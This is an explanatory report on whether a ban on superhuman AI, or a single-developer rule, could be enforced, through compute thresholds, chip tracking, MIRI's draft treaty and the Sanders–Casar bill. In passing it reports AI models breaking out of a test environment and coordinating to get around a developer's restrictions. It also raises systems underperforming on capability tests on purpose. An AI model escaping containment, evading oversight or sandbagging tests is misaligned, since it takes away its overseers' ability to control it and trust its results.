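# Could superhuman AI be banned or restricted to a single developer? Whether the rule could be enforced

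## The case that a ban could not be enforced, and what enforcement requires

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No developer has yet shown such a system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of it and that nobody is certain it is possible. Many people in the industry still expect it soon. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

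The expectation comes with a fear that people would permanently lose control of such a system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans opposed developing it before it is shown to be safe. Roussel and colleagues observe that most critics dispute the proposal's feasibility rather than its aim. These critics object that a state could build the system in secret, and that nobody could credibly stop a great power that did. The strength of that objection depends first on what a developer needs to build the system and how much of that others could detect.

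### What goes into a frontier system, and what an outsider can see

A frontier AI system, meaning one near the limit of what developers can currently achieve, consists of numbers called model weights, hundreds of billions of them or more. In training, computer chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights step by step to improve the outputs. Running the finished system to answer questions is called inference. Anyone who copies the weights has the system without having to repeat the training.

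Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usually used for training. At half that speed, one chip would take about 250 years to complete such a run, and 10,000 chips would take a little over nine days. Developers therefore use large clusters, and this dependence is the main reason to hope that a ban could be enforced.

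Such a cluster is hard to overlook. An essay in War on the Rocks describes it as an industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a semiconductor supply chain with few suppliers. Ownership is also concentrated. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union.

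It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products or a military programme. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research points out that large training runs need unusually fast connections between chips, and that inspectors who have sampled a data centre's workloads can learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic go with innocent use. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* claims that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes, which is too strong once inspectors have had some access. Outsiders can find a large data centre from satellite images and electricity records, but they lack the inspectors' baseline, so they need the owner's cooperation or a spy to establish its use.

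The other inputs leave fewer traces. Algorithms, the methods developers use to turn computing power into capability, fit in a file or in someone's head. They also keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cluster too small to matter today may matter in a few years. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for the research that matters most. An intelligence service can notice when many of them leave their jobs or stop publishing, but it cannot tell from that what they are working on.

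### Three different arrangements

People who want to restrict superintelligence have at least three arrangements in mind, and each gives an enforcer a different job.

Under a prohibition, nobody may build superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Its advocates include the campaign group ControlAI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, cites a bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026 and American legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, proposes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain ban superintelligence at home first and then assemble a coalition of states.

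A sole authorised developer is the only state, company or international body allowed to build superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project as an alternative to their own plan, but they also name a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their prohibition, so a sole developer can follow a ban.

Under the third arrangement, one country keeps its lead by denying rivals chips and know-how, without forbidding them to build anything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for tighter chip controls against China, better security, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. He also proposed that laboratories in democratic countries slow down and that they attempt to coordinate with Beijing. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* expects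 majorities in both American parties to support stronger export controls.

A policy of denial, a prohibition and a rule allowing only one authorised developer all require somebody to know where the chips are, but they restrict different things. Under a policy of denial, rivals have promised nothing, so enforcement only has to catch smugglers and thieves. The leading country remains free to build the dangerous system itself. Under a prohibition, a forbidden training run is a breach whoever conducts it. A single-developer rule permits the same run at the authorised developer's facility and forbids it everywhere else, and a thief who copies the weights immediately gets what the rule was meant to deny him.

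### The sceptical argument

The Economist wrote in September 2026 that enforcing limits on the training of very powerful systems "might prove harder than monitoring stockpiles of nuclear weapons". Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *Making AI safer is not impossible*, and the Russian agency ПРАЙМ repeated the comparison in *Economist оценил возможность ограничения развития ИИ* (2026). The Economist still considered making AI safer technically feasible, and said the main obstacle was mistrust, both between Washington and Beijing and between the American laboratories and their own government.

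According to the summary introducing Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?*, the financier George Soros holds that incentives to cheat are so strong that rules would have to be "globally enforceable", which he considers unattainable. An economics columnist concludes in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) that governments should certainly try but will in all probability fail. Amodei wants a slower pace, but on 30 November 2026 he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

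Put together from its various proponents, the argument runs:

1. The prize is large enough to tempt a state to cheat.
2. A secret state programme, which a government runs or protects and conceals, could escape detection.
3. If others did detect it, they would do so too late.
4. No one could punish or stop a violator that has nuclear weapons.
5. So the rule would bind only the honest.

The rule fails against a state that wants to cheat if the programme stays hidden, if others find it too late, or if they find it in time but are afraid to act. This gives the sceptic one logical advantage, because a defender of the rule has to answer all three possibilities.

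Sceptics can quote American leaders on how much is at stake. The New Indian Express reports that Donald Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued that a moratorium by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive announced at least $53 billion for a roadmap to superintelligence shortly after the October 2025 statement.

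On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no country would gain from building superintelligence, because it would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government that understood this, they say, would no more break a ban than start a nuclear war. They concede that a state might gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. The temptation to break a ban therefore depends on what leaders believe, and the leaders just quoted do not talk as if they expect superintelligence to kill them.

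The standard historical example of how secrecy limits a ban is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other states could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. The New Indian Express concludes that a treaty can ban only what others can see. Today, other states can see thousands of AI chips gathered in one place, but not what the chips are used for. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run facilities probably did not yet exist, and warned that this could change as governments took superintelligence more seriously.

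Whether enforcement comes too late depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs from starting the forbidden work to having the forbidden system. A rule can lengthen breakout time by giving up some useful computing. Scher and colleagues admit that their own draft, which lets existing chips go on running current AI systems, leaves a state able to break out quickly. They estimate that if the world scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A plan from October 2026, which two of its co-authors explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, would have manufacturers switch to chips that can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones.

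Advocates of a ban respond least well to the premise about nuclear-armed violators. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that signatories may have to use military force, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. They also mention North Korea, which built its bomb in defiance of international law and still has it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if a race endangers the racer too, rational states that can even roughly verify one another's conduct have little reason to cheat, so hardly anyone needs punishing. This argument again depends on whether leaders believe in that danger. Sabotage is an option between sanctions and war, and the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of it.

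The claim that a rule binds only the honest predates the current debate. The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (2023) warned that a state which slowed its AI development for ethical reasons risked handing "a devastating advantage to its less scrupulous rivals". That warning was about a state that slows down alone. A rule with inspections is different to the extent that the inspections work.

### What an enforceable rule needs

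Turned around, the premises give a list of what any enforceable rule must have.

1. A recognisable breach. A critic in the magazine Persuasion, who calls proposals of this kind "unrealistic and ineffectual", argues that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, and not something anyone can calculate. If he is right, inspectors could never establish that a system had crossed the line. The usual way round this is to forbid something countable, such as training above a compute threshold, a set amount of computing power.
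2. An account of the chips: how many exist, who holds them, and which sit in declared facilities that inspectors may monitor.
3. A search for what nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If inspectors watch 99% of a very large stock, the remaining 1% may still be enough for a forbidden run.
4. A response in time. Counting from the start of the forbidden work, the months until detection plus the months until effective action must come to less than the breakout time. Suppose breakout takes twelve months, inspectors find the site after eight, and governments argue for six. The search has succeeded and the rule has failed.
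5. Parties who stay in. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer did.

The record of arms control is discouraging on the last of these. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call it "the exception, rather than the rule" among states competing over weapons, and note that governments are reluctant to accept monitoring. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement on AI (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). But refusing to sign an agreement is different from being unable to enforce one, and The Economist's own article comes close to conflating the two.

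### Imperfect, too slow or worthless

"Unenforceable" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The claim that a ban could not be enforced can mean that some breaches would go unpunished. This is true of every law and usually hardly matters, but it matters more for superintelligence because a single successful violator might be enough to cause the catastrophe. Imperfect enforcement can still deter attempts, though. Suppose that a rule has a 90% chance each of detecting a secret programme, doing so early enough, and producing a response that works. If those chances are independent, it stops about 73% of attempts. The remaining 27% is frightening for the rest of the world, but a government would still have reason not to spend tens of billions of dollars on a project that others will probably halt.

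The claim that a ban could not be enforced can also mean that enforcement would come too late. That is a claim about timing, on a scale of months, and it may be true of one rule but false of another that leaves fewer chips in circulation. Whether a rule can be enforced can also depend on the activity it restricts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but serious technical and political barriers to verifying others, including those on mobile AI-enabled weapons.

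In its strongest sense, the claim that a ban could not be enforced means that the rule would make the world no safer, or even less safe, because a cheat would build superhuman AI first. To show this, a sceptic has to compare the rule with what would happen without it, which at present is an open race. A ban that broke down after fifteen years would have failed, but it would also have given people fifteen more years, whose value would depend on how they were used. To show that the rule does harm, the sceptic also has to show that the violator would gain a lead the others could not close once they found out. Parties that had kept their chips and researchers could resume work themselves, and Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspect a secret programme may have to weigh doing so.

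## Writing a rule whose breach can be recognised

Nobody can stop or punish a breach without first recognising it. Drafters have tried two ways to make breaches recognisable. Some forbid an outcome, the creation of a superintelligent system, and leave a regulator or court to judge when a system is superintelligent. Others limit an input, usually computing power, which inspectors can measure before anyone knows what the finished system can do. Sanders and Casar's American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, mainly takes the first approach, and MIRI's draft treaty takes the second.

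### Forbidding the outcome: the American and British bills

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, according to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the date as 3 September, but a press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". On 14 September, Casar said in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026) that the text would come out in the next few days.

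The bill, S. 5493, was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has already spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

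The bill makes artificial superintelligence illegal. It defines this as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their 23 September release, requires the system to exceed human performance in most domains. The earlier wording would have let a prosecutor charge a company whose model could reach the forbidden level with one cheap round of training. Under the later wording, the prosecutor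 would not have to guess what somebody might do to a model, but a company could stop just short of the forbidden level and wait. Even the later version sets a lower threshold than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which requires a substantial advantage in all or nearly all tasks.

A second prohibition covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

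Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business.

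Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament preceded the American one by about two weeks. A member's bill of this kind rarely becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time.

### Do current systems already break the rule?

Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026 that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which stated that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen also noted that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, although Casar pointed to the bill when an interviewer asked him how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work.

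The word "greatly" makes such a line hard to apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen acknowledges that people could disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A court would have to decide this before it could convict anyone, and different courts might reach different answers.

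The sponsors, though, appear to intend the bill to cover some current systems. Casar said in the September release that it would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, so a company might keep a model after altering it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the bill covers too much by accident, but it leaves unclear which models a company would have to alter on the day the law took effect.

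Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. The lower standard is useful because developers cannot be sure what a training run will produce. If prosecutors had to prove intent, almost any defendant could claim surprise. But the lower standard also leaves careful developers to guess how much risk a jury would consider serious.

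Politicians have also made the term "superintelligence" less clear. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that the American government would now write "super intelligence" in its documents instead of "artificial intelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. If officials use the word for every chatbot, a ban depends entirely on how its text defines it.

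### Does a breach show only once the system exists?

A ban on the outcome has a worse timing problem, because nobody can measure a system's abilities before someone has trained it. If the system is as dangerous as the sponsors fear, proof of the breach could come at the same time as the harm. Regulators cannot test the second definition directly, because they would have to let a system try to disempower humanity. They would have to infer the ability from safer tests, and a system that can deceive humans might do badly on those on purpose.

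The bill deals with this by putting other obligations in front of the main ban:

- It penalises attempts to violate or get around the prohibitions, so a prosecutor need not wait for a finished superintelligence.
- The list of precursor traits gives regulators something to test for in weaker systems.
- Developers would have to submit plans to the department before they began development, and obtain approval before public release.
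- An immediate pause would cover advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, according to The Next Web.

The pause would last until the department was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter.

The last item on that list is a limit on an input. A prosecutor could use computer logs to show that a company had passed 10²⁵ operations, without needing a theory of intelligence. So the American bill is meant to prevent an outcome, but during the pause it would do this by limiting the number of operations.

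Inside the United States that combination could work reasonably well, because the department could inspect models and a court could demand a company's records. A foreign government running a secret programme would not hand over its models or records. When WYSO's interviewer raised this point, Casar replied that Chinese models train on American ones, so American rules combined with export controls would slow dangerous development elsewhere. He added that a domestic law would show other countries that Washington was serious about a deal. Both may be true, but Washington still wouldn't know whether a system in a foreign laboratory had crossed the line. A rule between states therefore has to be written so that outsiders can establish a breach without testing the system.

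### Forbidding an input: the MIRI draft

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 tries to provide a rule whose breach can be recognised. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The coalition would control chips and restrict some research, and it could respond to violators with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last perhaps for decades and suggest building up to it in stages.

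The agreement sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and nobody monitors the run.

A separate rule bars anyone from keeping chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two standard servers, so a university department with three such servers would have to declare them.

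The 16-chip rule makes enforcement easier because an undeclared cluster is itself a breach, whatever its owner has used it for. If inspectors instead had to prove that a hidden cluster had carried out an illegal training run, they would need its logs, which its owner could delete. But the rule would also produce many harmless violations, such as someone forgetting to register a third server, and inspectors would have to pick out the serious ones.

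The drafters deliberately chose low thresholds. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so the limit should err on the low side. They also aim to stop development short of superintelligence, before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research. The American bill puts much the same danger first on its list of traits. But the drafters forbid the quantity of training that might produce this ability, so an inspector does not have to decide whether a particular model has it. They accept that this will also forbid many harmless models.

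The upper threshold is low enough to rule out repeating some training runs that companies have already completed. Besides DeepSeek-R1, Scher and colleagues mention gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that took slightly more compute, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models could stay in use, but nobody could train comparable models from scratch with that much compute. The parties could change the thresholds during the negotiations or afterwards.

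### From operations to machine time

A threshold in FLOP means little to an inspector until someone converts it into chips and days. The conversion is a division:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

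Sixteen such chips complete 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about three days. Reaching 10²⁷ operations, the top of the range of proposals, takes 100,000 chips about 290 days.

A developer who obeys MIRI's 16-chip limit would need about five years to finish a secret, prohibited run, by which time the parties may have changed the rules or found the chips. Enforcement of the prohibition can therefore rely on finding chips. The limit doesn't protect the lower threshold in this way, because sixteen chips reach 10²² in 18 days and a single chip does so in about 290. A developer with two legal servers could carry out a run that required approval, and the coalition would probably never know, so the monitored band depends on honest reporting by small developers.

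The 16-chip limit also becomes weaker if the parties later lower the prohibition. At 10²³ FLOP, 16 chips would need only about six months.

The assumptions affect the results, but they don't change a threshold's order of magnitude. If utilisation rises from 40% to 50%, every run takes a fifth less time. Chips also work faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. An H100 can run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers that training has usually used. A treaty would have to specify how to count these lower-precision operations, or a developer could argue that a run was smaller than inspectors believed.

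### Why the thresholds differ a thousandfold

Other thresholds are much higher than MIRI's. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* describes that figure as operations per second, but the order counted total operations. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed an outright ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

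The table shows how many chips it would take to reach each threshold in 90 days, using the speed and utilisation above. The cost is for the chips, at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it | Chips for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower threshold | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 3 | $100,000 |
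| Scher and colleagues, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | 320 | $10 million |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Pause, then federal approval | 3,200 | $100 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment and reporting | 3,200 | $100 million |
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Prohibition | 320,000 | $10 billion |

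A violator who takes longer needs fewer chips. Over a full year, about 80 chips would be enough for 10²⁴ FLOP and about 80,000 for 10²⁷.

The thresholds differ partly because the rules have different purposes. Biden's order and the EU act impose duties on the largest developers, and a low threshold would have created heavy paperwork for small firms and universities. No known model had reached 10²⁶ in 2023, so the order was aimed at the next generation. MIRI's proposal is meant to prevent the next generation, and its prohibition starts just below the training compute of models that already exist.

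The two outright ceilings, MIRI's and Aguirre's, still differ by a factor of a thousand. The disagreement is about how much risk to take when the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is unknown. The lower ceiling would block useful systems without preventing any harm if those capabilities need far more than 10²⁷ FLOP, but the higher one would allow a catastrophe if they need only 10²⁵. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If it falls threefold each year, as one estimate has it, a thousandfold difference amounts to a little over six years of progress.

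A high ceiling is also easier to enforce, because the computing sites that could breach it are harder to hide. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers and cooling is included, so 320,000 of them need about 450 megawatts. A country would struggle to hide a site of that size, or the purchase of $10 billion worth of chips. A 320-chip cluster draws about 450 kilowatts, which an ordinary industrial building can use without attracting attention. To enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷, inspectors have to find a few enormous data centres, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁴ requires them to find a cluster that a medium-sized company could afford, anywhere in the world. The lower ceiling gives more protection if inspectors can do that, but the higher one is more likely to be obeyed.

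### What a training limit misses

A count of training operations does not directly measure what a model can do, and developers can improve a model in several ways without a large new training run.

Post-training is further training of an existing model, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematical problems. DeepSeek made R1 this way from an earlier model, which had taken most of the total compute. If a rule counts only new operations, a developer could download a published model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 9 × 10²³ of its own, and stay below a limit of 10²⁴, even though the resulting model took nearly 6 × 10²⁴ in total. It could then do the same again. To prevent this, the rule must either add later training to the original total or set a separate, lower limit for post-training. Distillation poses a similar problem because it gives a small model some of a large one's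 ability for a fraction of the compute.

Developers can also use more compute when running a model. Many current systems give better answers when they work through a problem at length, or when many copies attempt it at once. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight for each fragment of a word it produces, so a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per fragment. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips could produce about 20 million fragments a second, though utilisation is usually lower when a model answers questions. None of this adds to the training total, but if the copies were working on AI research, they could be doing what the limit is meant to prevent.

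Aguirre's proposal addresses this by also capping the speed at which anyone may run an AI system at 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at top speed. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that chips in monitored facilities are running existing models and not training new ones, and they would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. After confirming that a cluster is only running a model, an inspector must also find out what the model is working on.

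A limit on new training would let companies keep the dangerous models they already have. The sponsors of the American bill built much of their case on such models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents had coordinated to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own models.

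Here a rule based on capabilities works better than one based on a count of operations. The American bill would let the department order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, however little compute its training took. The order would work if the department knew who held the weights. But DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and OpenAI those of gpt-oss-120B, for anyone to download, and neither company can recall the copies.

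## Tracking AI chips and checking how they are used

Chips are the easiest input to a frontier AI system for an enforcer to track, because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for enforcing an agreement on AI, and seven of them included a register of where the chips are.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres. (Aaron Scher later worked on MIRI's draft treaty.) They point out that a secret data centre may be hard to detect, and that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator may not need a single large building. It would still have to get its chips from a small number of factories.

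### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips pay other companies to manufacture them. Koopmanschap and Barten identify four stages that depend on very few suppliers:

- Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips.
- Advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates, comes almost entirely from TSMC in Taiwan.
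- High-bandwidth memory sits beside the logic and supplies it with data quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States are the only producers.
- Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this stage too, and no other company can match its scale.

Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation. In practice, the procedure might look like this:

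1. Inspectors at the chip factory count the finished pieces of silicon and record how many pass testing.
2. The packaging plant enters each completed chip in a register. Inspectors compare the total with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. If the plant received enough memory for 100,000 chips and registered 90,000, it has to explain the difference.
3. The server maker and every later buyer report each transfer. The authorities normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement.
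4. Inspectors at the data centre check serial numbers when the chips arrive, and cameras show whether any leave.
5. The owner destroys worn-out chips in front of an inspector.

Outsiders can already attempt a rough version of the comparison in step 2. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives public estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use.

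Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work for new chips as long as the supply chain stays as concentrated as it is now. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing a handful of plants. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret for some years yet. But their argument depends on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, and on China admitting inspectors to its own chip factories. Tracking new chips also would not cover the millions that companies have already installed.

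### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming individual owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

These are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the world total, which fits a total of 20 million.

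The remainder includes chips that are not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the category "Other" covers some owners whose holdings are well known, such as Tesla. Epoch AI relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and cannot demand sales records as an inspectorate could. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

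At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster of a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes and one of 10²⁷ in about a month. One owner is unlikely to have all the missing chips, and many may sit in small companies' server rooms. But the million is an upper limit only if chips with known owners stay where they are. A government could requisition chips from a company on Epoch AI's list without the list changing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, and it attributes rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's chips to particular facilities, although it had looked only for large ones.

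The estimate is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

The 20.2 million figure is certainly out of date as well. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a count published in January 2026 of chips equal to more than 15 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips of the type it makes for Google. If inspectors always failed to trace 5% of the stock, the number of missing chips would grow as fast as the stock.

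Tracking AI chips is easier because ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Inspectors could account for most of the total by visiting these five companies, but the rest would take far more work.

### What happened when America tried to control chips

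The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of chip control, and many chips got through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

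Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It then estimated sales inside China from journalists' reports of how many dealers there were and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. Both figures depend on guesses, most importantly that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips. Epoch AI based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

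Independent evidence also suggests that large quantities of controlled chips have reached China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for these chips. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the figures unreliable. Trade statistics also suggest large flows, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

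Smugglers mostly seem to divert chips after a server maker has assembled and sold them. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in connection with 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

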